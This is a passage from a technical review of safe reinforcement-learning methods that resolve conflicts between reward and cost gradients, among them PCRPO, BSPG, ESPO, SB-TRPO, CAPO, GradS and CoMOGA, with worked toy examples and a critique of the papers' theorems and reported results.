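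The confusion may come from an implementation that overwrites gradients as it goes. If it first replaces g_c with g_c⁺ and then tests g_r against g_c⁺, it finds no conflict because the two are perpendicular, so it leaves g_r unchanged and produces the one-sided formula. If the paper's "gradient surgery" experiment used that formula, it compared PCRPO with a faulty version of PCGrad. PCRPO combines the gradients the same way PCGrad does, but adds a rule for when to combine them.

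### Resolving conflict between actions

All the rules so far change the policy's parameters. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) applies the same geometry to the actions that an agent tries while collecting data. The method is off-policy, meaning it learns from stored experience, so the policy that gathers data can differ from the one being trained. Exploring only for reward can lead the agent into high-cost situations, and a physical robot incurs those costs during training even if its final policy is safe.

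In each state, the policy being trained draws actions from a normal distribution with a mean action and a covariance matrix Σ. The exploration policy shifts the mean in a promising direction. The algorithm finds this direction by taking gradients with respect to the action instead of the parameters, using learned estimates of future reward and cost. Both estimates are optimistic, so the reward estimate is high and the cost estimate is low. Li and colleagues define g_c to point towards higher cost, so the signs below are reversed.

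The test for conflict uses the inner product g_rᵀ Σ g_c, which gives more weight to action components that the policy varies more. This can change the measured angle considerably. If the second action component had four times the variance of the first, and the two were uncorrelated, the angle between the gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1) would be 117 degrees instead of 135.

If the estimated cost is within the limit, the exploration direction is g_r. If the cost is above the limit, Li and colleagues' Policy-MGDA rule starts from the Lagrangian direction g_r + λg_c, where λ is the current penalty weight. The rule keeps this direction if it harms neither reward nor safety, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest vector that harms neither.

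Despite its name, the rule does not compute MGDA's minimum-norm vector. With Σ equal to the identity matrix, its effect on the running example depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Lagrangian direction | Policy-MGDA direction | Inner product with g_r | Inner product with g_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |

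When λ is too small the result is g_r⁺, and when it is too large the result is λg_c⁺. Up to length, Policy-MGDA therefore clips the Lagrangian weight to the range that harms neither goal, here from 1 to 2. This seems a sensible compromise, since λ still carries information about past violations, which the purely geometric rules ignore. The price is that a clipped update sits on the edge of the wedge and leaves one goal unimproved to first order. (The published formula also has a fourth case, in which the Lagrangian direction harms both goals. With λ ≥ 0 this can't happen, because the squared length of g_r + λg_c would have to be negative.)

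A separate rule sets the step length, starting from the longest step that keeps the exploration policy within a set distance of the policy in training. If the step would raise cost according to the average estimate, the algorithm shortens it as needed to keep the predicted increase within the remaining budget, or skips it if no budget remains. The algorithm also adjusts the permitted distance based on the costs of recent episodes.

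None of this guarantees that exploration stays within the limit. Li and colleagues assume accurate value estimates throughout the derivation, and acknowledge that the method does not control the cost of data collection effectively early in training, when the estimates are poor. The conflict rule's contribution also depends on the task. In their simulated navigation tasks, where obstacles are sparse, the rule was used less than 10% of the time in the first 200,000 steps, and less than 2% in one task.

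## Deciding when to blend and when to follow one gradient

Projected updates vanish when the reward and cost gradients are 180 degrees apart, regardless of the policy's safety cost. A safe reinforcement-learning method therefore needs a second rule, based on the cost limit, to decide when to blend the gradients and how strongly to reduce cost. PCRPO sets a band of cost values around the limit. BSPG adds a correction proportional to the constraint residual, SB-TRPO requires a share of cost reduction from every step, and CAPO predicts how a reward step will affect cost before taking it.

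### PCRPO's slack band

PCRPO (projection constraint-rectified policy optimization), the method of Gu and colleagues, starts from CRPO and replaces its single threshold with two. Write h⁻ and h⁺ for the widths of the band below and above the cost limit b. In each iteration the algorithm estimates the current cost and chooses an update accordingly:

| Estimated cost | Angle between g_r and g_c | Update |
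|---|---|---|
| Below b − h⁻ | any | g_r |
| Between b − h⁻ and b + h⁺ | up to 90° | average of g_r and g_c |
| Between b − h⁻ and b + h⁺ | above 90° | average of g_r⁺ and g_c⁺ |
| Above b + h⁺ | any | g_c |

If both widths are zero, this is CRPO without its tolerance.

The method has three slack settings, which place the band below the limit, above it, or on both sides. The paper's prose and its printed algorithm list the two one-sided settings in opposite orders, so it is safer to describe a setting than to number it. A band below the limit is the cautious choice because the algorithm starts blending in the cost gradient before the policy reaches the limit and uses only the cost gradient once the policy exceeds it. With a band above the limit, the algorithm follows only the reward gradient until the policy's cost reaches the limit b, then blends the two gradients while the cost exceeds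 b by up to h⁺.

The band also has to be wide enough for the policy to land in it. For the toy robot with three gaits, one reward step of length 1 raised the cost from 0.25 to 0.41. If the band is narrower than that increase, a single step can take the policy from one side to the other, and the algorithm then alternates between reward and cost steps much as CRPO does.

PCRPO shrinks the slack during training. As printed, the rule is

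h ← h − h/T

where T is the total number of iterations. Each iteration multiplies the slack by 1 − 1/T, so after T iterations a fraction (1 − 1/T)^T remains, which is about 1/e, or 37%. If the rule subtracted a fixed fraction of the *initial* slack, the band would close exactly at the end of training. As printed, it never closes.

### What PCRPO's theorem proves

The theory in the PCRPO paper concerns the unweighted sum of the two goals, F = J_r − J_c. It shows that blended steps improve F when the angle between the gradients is below 180 degrees. A short calculation explains why. For the averaged symmetric projection d, the inner products with g_r and g_c add up to

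(g_r + g_c) · d = ½ sin²φ (|g_r|² + |g_c|²)

If the gradient of F changes at a rate of at most L, a step of length α along d then satisfies

change in F ≥ (α/2)(1 − αL/2) sin²φ (|g_r|² + |g_c|²)

which is positive for any α below 2/L, unless φ is 180 degrees or both gradients are zero.

This is a weak guarantee for a constrained problem. A step that lowers reward by 1 and cost by 2 improves F, so the theorem does not ensure that each goal improves. A sufficiently short step does improve both, but that follows from the geometry of projection and may need a smaller α. F does not include the limit b, and it applies a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, so measuring cost in different units changes what counts as progress. An improvement in F under blending also does not imply that reward-only steps improve F, since they can raise cost by more than they raise reward.

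Later papers describe this theory inconsistently. Fan and colleagues say that PCRPO converges to a KKT point that meets the limit, which is a much stronger result than improvement of F. Gu and colleagues, in their paper on ESPO, a successor to PCRPO, state that no theoretical analysis of PCRPO exists. PCRPO does have a theorem, but it doesn't establish convergence to the constrained optimum.

### A policy stuck above its limit

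A problem with two parameters, x and y, shows what can go wrong at 180 degrees. Let

J_r = −[(x − 3)² + y²]

J_c = x² + y²

with a cost limit of 1. The reward gradient always points towards (3, 0) and the cost-descent gradient towards (0, 0). The constrained optimum is (1, 0), with a reward of −4.

Give PCRPO a band from 1 to 1.5 that does not shrink, start the policy at (2, 0.5), where the cost is 4.25, and take very short steps. Cost-only steps carry the policy straight towards the origin until the cost reaches 1.5, at about (1.19, 0.30). The angle between the gradients there is 157 degrees, so the algorithm begins to project. For a while this works as intended, raising reward and lowering cost as the policy slides towards the x-axis. It arrives near (1.2, 0), where

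g_r = (3.6, 0) and g_c = (−2.4, 0)

The gradients are exactly opposite, so both projections are zero and the policy stops changing. Its cost is 1.44, 44% over the limit, and more training doesn't change that. The policy also hasn't maximised the sum F, which is −4.68 here. F peaks at −4.5 at (1.5, 0), where the cost is 2.25.

The stopping point depends on where the policy begins to blend. If it enters the band at (1, 0.7), it stops at a cost of about 1.20. With a band from 0.5 to 1.5, a policy that begins at (0.6, 0.6) stops at a cost of about 0.59. This is safe, but the policy's reward of −4.99 is about one unit worse than the optimum.

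Noise keeps the policy moving, because estimated gradients are never exactly opposite, but it does not move the policy towards the limit. If the two estimates carry independent noise of equal size, a second-order calculation gives a slow average drift in favour of the longer gradient, which at (1.2, 0) is the reward gradient. The cost then rises slowly until the policy leaves the band and a cost-only step pushes it back.

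### Shrinking the band

A shrinking band frees the policy from (1.2, 0). If h⁺ starts at 0.5, it falls below 0.44 after roughly an eighth of the run under the printed rule. From then on the policy is above the band, so it takes a cost-only step whenever the falling upper edge overtakes it. Where it ends up depends on how far the edge falls:

| Rule for h⁺, starting from 0.5 | Final upper edge | Final policy | Final cost |
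|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.50 | (1.20, 0) | 1.44 |
| h ← h − h/T, as printed | 1.18 | (1.09, 0) | 1.18 |
| Linear decrease to zero | 1.00 | (1.00, 0) | 1.00 |

The printed rule would leave this policy 18% over the limit, while a linear decrease would bring it to within one step of the optimum.

When the band closes during training, the alternation between reward and cost steps returns once the band is narrower than the change in cost from a single step, unless the step length shrinks as well. PCRPO with a closing band therefore blends the gradients early in training and ends up switching between them. This is a reasonable schedule, but it weakens the claim that blending removes the oscillation.

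### BSPG: a term driven by the residual

Boundary-seeking policy gradient (BSPG), the method of Fan and colleagues, has no band. Write δ for the constraint residual. With g_c pointing towards lower cost, the update is

d = g_r⁺ + κ δ g_c / (|g_c| + ε)

where κ is a positive coefficient fixed in advance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The tangential term g_r⁺ is the one-sided projection, which leaves cost unchanged to first order, and BSPG applies it whether or not the gradients conflict. The normal term lowers cost when the policy is over the limit and raises it when the policy is under.

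At (1.2, 0) the tangential term is zero but the residual is 0.44, so the update is κ · 0.44 · (−1, 0), ignoring ε. The policy moves towards (1, 0), slowing as the residual shrinks. From (0.5, 0), where the residual is −0.75, it moves outwards to the same point. The update needs no band because the size of the push depends on the distance to the limit.

The update has the same form as a Lagrangian step, g_r + λg_c, with

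λ = −(g_r · g_c)/|g_c|² + κδ/(|g_c| + ε)

When the gradients conflict, the first part of λ is the lower end of the range of weights that improve both goals. A positive residual raises λ into that range, so cost falls, and reward still rises unless the residual pushes λ past the upper end. BSPG recomputes λ from scratch at each step, so λ cannot lag behind the cost as a learned multiplier does, but any error in the estimated residual directly affects the update.

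Fan and colleagues prove that δ converges to zero from either side, assuming exact gradients, smooth objectives, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and a cost gradient whose length stays above some μ > 0 and below some G. The proof follows the quantity V = ½δ². The tangential term leaves V unchanged to first order, while the normal term reduces it, so that

V after the step ≤ V − α · κμ²/(G + ε) · δ² + (a constant) · α²

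Summing this over T steps of a constant length proportional to 1/√T shows that the average of δ² is at most of order 1/√T. A typical residual δ is therefore at most of order T^(−1/4), and cutting this bound by a factor of ten takes ten thousand times as many steps.

The practical algorithm differs from this in several ways. It runs on top of PPO, a standard policy-optimisation method, and scales both gradients to a length of about 1. It also replaces δ with an estimate from a learned cost predictor, corrected using the latest batch. Fan and colleagues call this estimate a heuristic and do not claim that it is unbiased. The residual is in units of cost and can easily be 10 or more when the limit is 25, while the rescaled tangential term is never longer than 1. The algorithm therefore clips the residual at a preset maximum, and that maximum and κ determine how strongly the boundary dominates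 the update.

### When the best policy is inside the limit

BSPG moves the policy to the cost limit even when the best policy lies well inside it. If the cost limit in the two-parameter problem is raised from 1 to 16, the policy with the highest reward is (3, 0). Its cost is only 9, so the constraint is inactive. When BSPG starts at this policy, the reward gradient is zero, but the residual is −7, so the update pushes the policy outwards. It settles at (4, 0), where the cost has risen from 9 to 16 and the reward has dropped from 0 to −1.

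At (4, 0), g_r = (−2, 0) and g_c = (−8, 0). The two gradients point in the same direction, so a step along either would improve both goals. BSPG still doesn't move, because the tangential term removes all of g_r and the residual is zero.

This is consistent with the convergence theorem, but a reader could be misled by the theorem. It guarantees the KKT conditions only if the policy that training converges to is also a local maximum within the limit, and (4, 0) isn't one. Here the formula for λ gives −0.25, and a KKT multiplier can't be negative. Fan and colleagues do say that λ can be negative away from a KKT point. A final cost close to the limit is therefore evidence that BSPG reached its target, but the target is right only if the constraint is active at the optimum, which practitioners often don't know.

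Fan and colleagues compare BSPG favourably with ordinary Lagrangian methods, in which the multiplier stops at zero and "the boundary signal is lost". But losing that signal is correct when the constraint is inactive. A simple repair, then, is to replace λ with zero whenever the formula makes it negative. The update becomes g_r, so the policy at (4, 0) returns to (3, 0) and stays there.

With exact gradients and nonzero g_c, the repaired rule's update can be zero only at KKT points. If λ isn't clipped, the tangential and normal terms are perpendicular, so both must be zero, and the policy is at the limit with g_r = −λg_c and λ ≥ 0. If λ is clipped, the update is zero only where g_r is zero, and the formula for λ then implies a negative residual. This does not prove that the repaired rule converges.

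### ESPO: more samples under conflict

ESPO (efficient safe policy optimization) keeps PCRPO's three regimes and uses the angle for a further purpose, which is to decide how much data to collect. Starting from a default sample size X, it sets the next sample size to

X(1 + ζ⁺) if the policy is inside the band and the angle exceeds 90 degrees

X(1 + ζ⁻) otherwise

where ζ⁺ is positive and ζ⁻ is negative. Outside the band the algorithm follows a single gradient, so ESPO treats those iterations as free of conflict and collects less data, even if the policy is far over its limit.

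Collecting more samples when the gradients conflict makes sense, although the paper's case for it rests mostly on intuition. When the gradients nearly oppose each other, projection removes most of each one but not a proportionate share of the noise. At 170 degrees, g_r⁺ is 17% as long as g_r. Sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so estimating g_r⁺ to the same relative accuracy as at 90 degrees would take about 33 times as many samples. The required sample size therefore grows with the angle, which a single increase at 90 degrees only crudely approximates.

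The angle is also an indirect measure of how much data is needed. Short, noisy gradients may need many more samples even when they agree, and long, precisely measured ones may need no extra samples even when they conflict. The ESPO paper (Gu et al.) notes that earlier adaptive-sampling methods base the sample size on the variance of the estimates. Using both the angle and the variance seems better than using either alone, since the relevant quantity is the noise relative to the length of the *projected* gradient. When the constraint is active, successful training also ends with the gradients nearly 180 degrees apart, so ESPO would keep using the larger sample size as long as the policy stays in the band.

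Gu and colleagues prove that ESPO converges in the same setting and at the same 1/√T rate as CRPO, and they say that the rate also holds for PCRPO. Like CRPO's theorem, theirs covers a policy drawn at random from the run, while the practical algorithm returns the last policy. The theorem also sets the upper slack h⁺ to order 1/√T, so the band it covers is narrow when the run is long. It doesn't support using a wide, fixed band like the one that trapped the policy at a cost of 1.44.

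The second result, on oscillation, is that if the weights on the two gradients are chosen suitably in each iteration, then once the cost has fallen to b + h⁺ or below, it stays there, and every later update gives some weight to reward. This applies only to suitable weights and doesn't cover a fixed equal average. A blended step counts as a reward step however little weight reward receives, both in this result and in the paper's tally for the humanoid task, where 99.4% of ESPO's updates included reward. The third result is that ESPO needs fewer samples than the same method with a fixed sample size, though it doesn't specify how many fewer.

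### SB-TRPO: a required share of cost reduction

Wagner and colleagues' safety-biased trust region policy optimisation (SB-TRPO) addresses tasks with a cost limit of zero. As in other trust-region methods, each update may change the policy's action probabilities by only a set amount on average. SB-TRPO maximises reward while requiring each update to achieve at least a fraction β, called the safety bias, of the largest cost reduction possible under that restriction. At β = 1 this is essentially CPO. Wagner and colleagues use β = 0.75 in their main experiments.

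A smaller β solves CPO's problem in the two-state example because part of each update can then go toward learning to behave safely in the rewarding state instead of avoiding it. For finite problems and the exact version of the update, cost provably converges to its minimum for any positive β. If β is below 1, reward also converges to the best value attainable at that minimum cost.

The proof of the second part uses mixtures of policies. Suppose the run were approaching a policy with minimum cost but less than the best reward. Mixing in a small enough amount of a policy with equal cost and higher reward would give a slightly better policy that is still within the trust region. Mixing the current policy with this slightly better one, which gets weight β, would remove a fraction β of the remaining excess cost, as required, and also increase reward. The update would eventually have to make such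 an improvement, so the run could not have been approaching the inferior policy.

The practical version computes two steps, Δ_r and Δ_c, which are the best steps in the trust region for reward alone and for cost alone. It then combines them as

Δ = (1 − μ)Δ_r + μΔ_c

with the smallest μ between 0 and 1 that achieves the required cost reduction. A line search then shortens the step if it changes the policy too much or raises the estimated cost.

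How reward fares depends on the angle. Let φ be the angle between the natural gradients, and measure progress on each goal as a fraction of what the best step for that goal alone would achieve. To first order the combined step makes progress μ + (1 − μ) cos φ on cost. Setting this equal to β gives

μ = (β − cos φ)/(1 − cos φ)

progress on reward = 1 + cos φ − β

If cos φ is greater than β, the reward step already cuts cost enough and μ is zero. Reward rises only if cos φ > β − 1, which for β = 0.75 means an angle below about 104 degrees. Wagner and colleagues' theorem is slightly conservative because it guarantees an improvement only up to 90 degrees.

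The combined step is also worse than it has to be. Because it averages two steps that point in different directions, it is shorter than the trust region allows. The exact solution of the linearised problem uses the full length and makes an angle of arccos β, here 41 degrees, with the best cost step. For β = 0.75, progress on reward compares as follows:

| Angle φ | Combined step | Exact solution |
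|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 90° | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 120° | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| 150° | −0.62 | −0.32 |
| 180° | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Both steps reduce cost by the same amount, but at 120 degrees the exact solution increases reward while the approximation decreases it. Wagner and colleagues avoid the exact solution because it is numerically fragile when the trust-region matrix is badly conditioned. The exact solution lies in the plane of Δ_r and Δ_c, so it could be constructed from these two steps, which the algorithm already computes. But calculating the weights involves dividing by sin φ, which magnifies errors as the conflict grows.

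SB-TRPO can't get stuck when the gradients are 180 degrees apart, since it always requires a cost reduction if one is available. In the two-parameter problem, it would leave (1.2, 0) at once, but it would also pass (1, 0) and continue to the origin, where the cost is zero and the reward is −9. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't directly support positive cost limits. If some cost is acceptable, the required reduction would have to depend on the residual, for instance by falling to zero at the limit.

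### Checking a reward step to second order

PCRPO, BSPG and SB-TRPO all choose their directions from first-order information. Liu, Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *CAPO*, a two-page student abstract, add the curvature of the cost. If the cost is over the limit, CAPO takes a cost step, as CRPO does. Otherwise it predicts how a full step along g_r would change the cost:

predicted change = −g_c · g_r + ½ g_rᵀ H g_r

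where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J_c. If the prediction is zero or negative, CAPO takes the reward step. If it is positive, CAPO multiplies the step by

k = 2(g_c · g_r)/(g_rᵀ H g_r)

or by 1 if k is larger than 1. The factor k makes the predicted change zero.

This works when the gradients agree but the cost curves upwards so sharply that a full reward step would overshoot and raise it. Then k is between 0 and 1 and shortens the step to a length at which the predicted cost is unchanged. The rule fails under gradient conflict, the situation it is meant to handle, because g_c · g_r is then negative. If the curvature along g_r is positive, k is also negative and the update moves against the reward gradient. If the curvature is negative and the check still predicts a rise in cost, k is above 1, so the cap leaves the harmful step unchanged.

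The reversal occurs in the two-parameter problem at (0.5, 0), where the cost is 0.25 against a limit of 1, so most of the budget is unused. The gradients are (5, 0) and (−1, 0), and the predicted change in cost is 5 + 25 = 30, so k = 2 · (−5)/50 = −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the policy moves to (0.4, 0), which lowers the reward from −6.25 to −6.76. With a learning rate of 1, it moves to (−0.5, 0), where the cost is unchanged but the reward falls to −12.25.

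Two changes would make the check more useful. It should evaluate the step that the algorithm will actually take, including the learning rate, and it should compare the predicted cost with the limit instead of forbidding any increase. The largest permissible step length α then solves

J_c − α(g_c · g_r) + ½ α² g_rᵀ H g_r = b

At (0.5, 0) this is 0.25 + 5α + 25α² = 1, which gives α = 0.1 and takes the policy directly to the optimum at (1, 0). The result is exact only because the toy cost is quadratic and the reward gradient happens to point at the optimum. In general, rescaling g_r can bring a policy to the limit but can't move it along the limit towards higher reward. That requires changing the direction of the update, as BSPG's tangential term does.

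## Handling several safety constraints at once

Many tasks have more than one safety constraint. A self-driving car has to stay in its lane, avoid other vehicles and keep up with traffic, and each requirement can have its own cost and limit. The cost gradients can then conflict with one another as well as with the reward gradient. They can also point in nearly the same direction, and an algorithm that adds them up then counts the same danger twice.

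### Costs that duplicate or oppose one another

*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024; preprint December 2023) defines two constraints as redundant if the cosine of the angle between their gradients is at least κ, and as conflicting if it is at most −σ, where κ and σ are thresholds chosen in advance. In its driving example, lane keeping and collision avoidance are redundant, while lane keeping and minimum speed conflict. If a car were drifting towards a vehicle in the next lane, braking and steering back would reduce the lane-keeping and collision costs, but braking would also bring the car closer to the minimum speed. The labels depend on the current policy, so the same two constraints may be neither redundant nor conflicting later in training.

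For example, let g_1, g_2 and g_3 be the cost-descent gradients for lane keeping, collision avoidance and minimum speed, each of length 1. The cosine is 0.95 between g_1 and g_2, −0.8 between g_1 and g_3, and −0.7 between g_2 and g_3. A step along the sum g_1 + g_2 + g_3 has inner products of 1.15, 1.25 and −0.5 with the three gradients. It lowers the first two costs but raises the third, because g_1 and g_2 point in nearly the same direction and together outweigh g_3.

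Yao and colleagues argue that although averaging the constraint gradients should in principle still lead to the optimal policy, redundant constraints make the agent too cautious during learning, and conflicting ones can trap it in a local optimum. In a Lagrangian method, for example, redundancy leads to excess caution through the multipliers. If two identical costs are over their limits, both multipliers rise at once, so the total penalty grows twice as fast as it would for one cost and is more likely to overshoot.

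Having several constraints also changes what the angles mean at the optimum. The KKT conditions become

g_r + λ_1 g_1 + λ_2 g_2 + … = 0

where each λ_i is at least zero and is positive only if constraint i is active. The reward gradient therefore has to oppose a weighted sum of the cost gradients, but it need not oppose each of them. Take g_r = (1, 1), g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (−2, −1). The three vectors add up to zero, so both multipliers are 1. Yet the angle between g_r and g_1 is only 45 degrees. Relaxing the first limit would still raise reward, because the policy could use the extra room to offset the second cost. With a single active constraint, an angle approaching 180 degrees was a sign of convergence, but no such reading is available here.

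Pairwise angles can also miss a deadlock. Three gradients of equal length in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the other two, sum to zero. No direction improves all three goals to first order, although no two of them are directly opposed. (Gradients with many components rarely lie exactly in one plane, but the closer they come to such an arrangement, the less any single step can achieve for all of them.)

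### How GradS selects a gradient

Gradient shaping (GradS), the method of Yao and colleagues, modifies the cost part of a Lagrangian update. An ordinary method with N constraints follows

d = g_r + λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_N g_N

At every update, GradS replaces the sum of cost terms with a single term, which it chooses as follows:

1. Shuffle the constraints into a random order.
2. Keep the first gradient.
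3. Go through the rest in order, and keep each one only if its cosine with every gradient kept so far lies strictly between −σ and κ.
4. Draw one of the kept gradients at random, with equal probability.
5. Multiply it by its own λ and by K/N, where K is the number of gradients kept.

In the driving case, set κ to 0.9 and σ to 0.5. Whichever gradient comes first, the other two are either too similar to it or too opposed, so GradS discards both. It keeps one gradient out of three and scales it by 1/3. Since each gradient has a one-in-three chance of coming first, the expected cost term is

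(1/3) · (1/3) · (g_1 + g_2 + g_3)

if the multipliers are all 1. This is one ninth of the plain sum. The table shows the first-order reduction in each cost, with negative numbers for increases:

| Cost term | Lane keeping | Collision | Minimum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.15 | 1.25 | −0.50 |
| GradS, if it draws g_1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | −0.27 |
| GradS, if it draws g_2 | 0.32 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
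| GradS, if it draws g_3 | −0.27 | −0.23 | 0.33 |
| GradS on average | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Shortest weighted average, ½(g_1 + g_3) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

On average, then, GradS follows the same direction as the plain sum, and the two duplicates still outweigh the minimum-speed constraint. The selection would remove the double counting if g_3 were perpendicular to the other two gradients. GradS would then always keep g_3 and one of the duplicates, so the expected cost term would be (½g_1 + ½g_2 + g_3)/3, with the duplicates together counting as one constraint.

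The last row of the table shows the minimum-norm rule, MGDA, applied to the costs alone. It gives g_2 no weight and lowers all three costs. So a rule that solves for the weights can handle duplicates and conflicts without any thresholds, at least when the gradients are exact.

### How much cost pressure remains

The factor of one ninth applies to the cost gradients but not to the reward gradient, so the costs have much less influence on the policy update relative to the reward. Some of the reward that GradS gains over the plain sum may therefore come from a weaker penalty.

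This explanation is incomplete for two reasons. First, each multiplier keeps rising as long as its cost stays above the limit, and multipliers nine times as large would cancel the factor entirely. The scaling should therefore matter most early in training, when a weak penalty lets the policy explore. Second, one of the paper's baselines picks a constraint uniformly at random, without filtering or scaling. Its expected cost term is a third of the plain sum, which is stronger than that of GradS in the driving case, yet its policies break the limits by far more. If weaker pressure were the whole explanation, the GradS policies would break them by more.

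A baseline that multiplies the plain sum by 1/9, or by the average factor GradS applied, would separate the effect of selection from the effect of scaling. None of the paper's three baselines does this.

### A bound with a term that doesn't vanish

Yao and colleagues give a convergence result for the cost part of the update alone. Let u_t be the cost term that GradS uses at step t. Then the average of |u_t|² over T steps is at most

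(V_0 − V*)/(Tα) + M²(N_R + N_C) + αM²L/2

Here V_0 is the initial cost, V* is the lowest achievable cost, α is the learning rate, M is the maximum length of any cost gradient, and L limits the curvature. N_R and N_C are the average numbers of redundant and conflicting constraints that GradS discards per step.

The first term vanishes as training goes on, and a small learning rate makes the last one small, but the middle term stays large as long as GradS keeps discarding constraints. Leaving the multipliers aside, u_t is one cost gradient times a factor of at most 1, so |u_t|² cannot exceed M². If GradS discards at least one constraint per step on average, the bound is above M² and therefore holds for any algorithm of this form, even one that doesn't converge. In the driving case, the maximum of |u_t|² is M²/9, while the bound is above 2M².

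Even a tight bound would give little assurance of safety, since a small cost gradient doesn't imply that the costs are within their limits. Yao and colleagues argue that the extra terms help because settling near a stationary point, instead of at one, lets the policy avoid local optima. That may happen, but an upper bound on the error can't establish it. They also infer that the multipliers stay bounded, assuming only that some policy meets all the limits. In general, that conclusion requires a policy that keeps every cost strictly below its limit.

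### Results with two and three costs

The experiments provide stronger evidence than the theory. Yao and colleagues tested GradS on simulated robots from two benchmarks, Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, with up to three costs per task: one for crossing a boundary or hitting an obstacle, one for moving too fast, and one for moving too slowly. Tasks with the first two costs represent redundancy, and tasks with all three add a conflict. On Bullet-Safety-Gym, where a ball, car or drone has to follow a circle, they combined GradS with Lagrangian versions of four standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO, SAC and DDPG). On Safety-Gymnasium they used only PPO. Each reported result is an average over five random seeds and 20 episodes.

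The experiments compared GradS with the plain sum, a "min-max" rule that penalises only the most violated constraint, and a baseline labelled "CRPO". This baseline is a Lagrangian variant that selects one constraint at random for each update. Unlike the original CRPO, it always includes the reward gradient and may apply its cost term to a constraint that the policy already meets, so its results are not evidence about CRPO itself.

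For the three-cost tasks on Bullet-Safety-Gym, the paper prints these averages over the four base algorithms. Each cell gives the reward, then the worst of the three costs as a multiple of its limit, so a value above 1 is a violation:

| Task | GradS | Plain sum | "CRPO" variant | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 293 / 0.77 | 164 / 1.68 | 504 / 2.92 | 99 / 1.81 |
| Car-Circle | 197 / 0.72 | 22 / 2.94 | 213 / 1.44 | 5 / 2.73 |
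| Drone-Circle | 551 / 1.01 | 312 / 1.75 | 633 / 3.06 | 314 / 1.70 |

On average, GradS earns more reward than the plain sum at a much lower safety cost on all three tasks. It keeps the mean worst cost at or below the limit in eight of the 12 combinations of task and base algorithm, and exceeds the limit by between 1% and 18% in the other four. The plain sum stays within the limit in none of the 12, and the other two baselines do so in one each.

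With two redundant costs, GradS earned more reward than the plain sum, for example 367 against 230 on Drone-Circle, but it met the limit in only five of 12 combinations, compared with seven for the plain sum. Either weaker pressure to reduce cost or relief from excessive caution would produce higher reward and slightly higher cost, and these results don't show which occurred. On Car-Goal, a Safety-Gymnasium task with two costs, the random-selection variant did slightly better than GradS on both reward and cost.

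Yao and colleagues also increased the number of costs on Ball-Circle and found that GradS performed consistently, while the plain sum and min-max struggled to learn safe policies. They created the additional costs by slightly changing the existing speed thresholds and boundary positions, so most were presumably near-copies of the original ones. GradS is designed for this case, and the result may not carry over to many truly different constraints.

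Some of the printed numbers may be wrong. The reward for the "CRPO" variant on Ball-Circle is printed as 504, but the four rows above it average 696. On Ball-Circle with two costs, the min-max average is printed as 201, but the rows average 251, which puts min-max level with GradS instead of well behind it. In Car-Goal with three costs, the rewards for GradS and the plain sum differ only in sign (2.22 ± 5.20 and −2.22 ± 5.20), which suggests a copying error. None of this changes the overall pattern for three costs, which also appears in the individual rows.

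### Why the order of projections matters

With three or more reward and cost gradients, projection-based methods usually perform the projections one after another, and a later projection can undo an earlier one. This doesn't happen with two gradients, because each has only one other to project against.

Let

g_r = (2, 0, 1), g_1 = (−1, 1, 0), g_2 = (0, −1, 0)

The reward gradient g_r conflicts with g_1 and is perpendicular to g_2. Projecting g_r against g_1 gives (1, 1, 1), which conflicts with g_2. Projecting that result against g_2 gives (1, 0, 1), which conflicts with g_1 again. In the opposite order, the algorithm first finds no conflict with g_2, then projects against g_1 and stops at (1, 1, 1), which conflicts with g_2.

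| Procedure | Update | Inner product with g_r | With g_1 | With g_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g_1 first, then g_2 | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| g_2 first, then g_1 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Both at once | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Either order raises one of the costs, and the update satisfies only the constraint that comes last. PCGrad picks the order at random, which spreads the increase over both costs but does not remove it. The average of the two updates has an inner product of −0.5 with each cost gradient. Repeating the sequence helps here. The next rounds, starting with g_1, give (0.5, 0, 1) and (0.25, 0, 1), which approach the joint solution. The problem disappears if the cost gradients are perpendicular, since projecting against one then leaves the inner product with the other unchanged.

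The random shuffle in GradS similarly affects which constraints count. In the driving case, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.75 means that collision avoidance and minimum speed no longer qualify as conflicting. Lane keeping is still too similar to collision avoidance and too opposed to minimum speed, so GradS keeps it only if it comes first in the shuffle. GradS keeps the other two together whenever either of them comes first. The expected cost term becomes (g_1 + 2g_2 + 2g_3)/9, which gives lane keeping half the weight of each other constraint, regardless of how badly the car keeps its lane.

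### Solving for all constraints jointly

An algorithm can avoid the ordering problem by imposing every requirement at once and solving for the step. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this for tasks with several rewards as well as several costs. Their method, CoMOGA (constrained multi-objective gradient aggregator), turns the rewards into constraints too. If all costs are within their limits, it finds the shortest step d that satisfies

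g_i · d ≥ ω_i ε |g_i| for every reward i

J_k − g_k · d ≤ b_k for every cost k

where g_i is the gradient of reward i, ω_i is a preference weight between 0 and 1, ε is the largest permitted step, and g_k, J_k and b_k are the descent gradient, current value and limit of cost k. (The method can also measure the length of steps as natural gradients do.) The quantity ε|g_i| is the most that reward i could gain from a step of length ε, so ω_i is the share of that gain that the user asks for. Changing the units of a reward has no effect on the direction. Each cost may rise as far as its limit, which means that the constraint residual enters the calculation directly.

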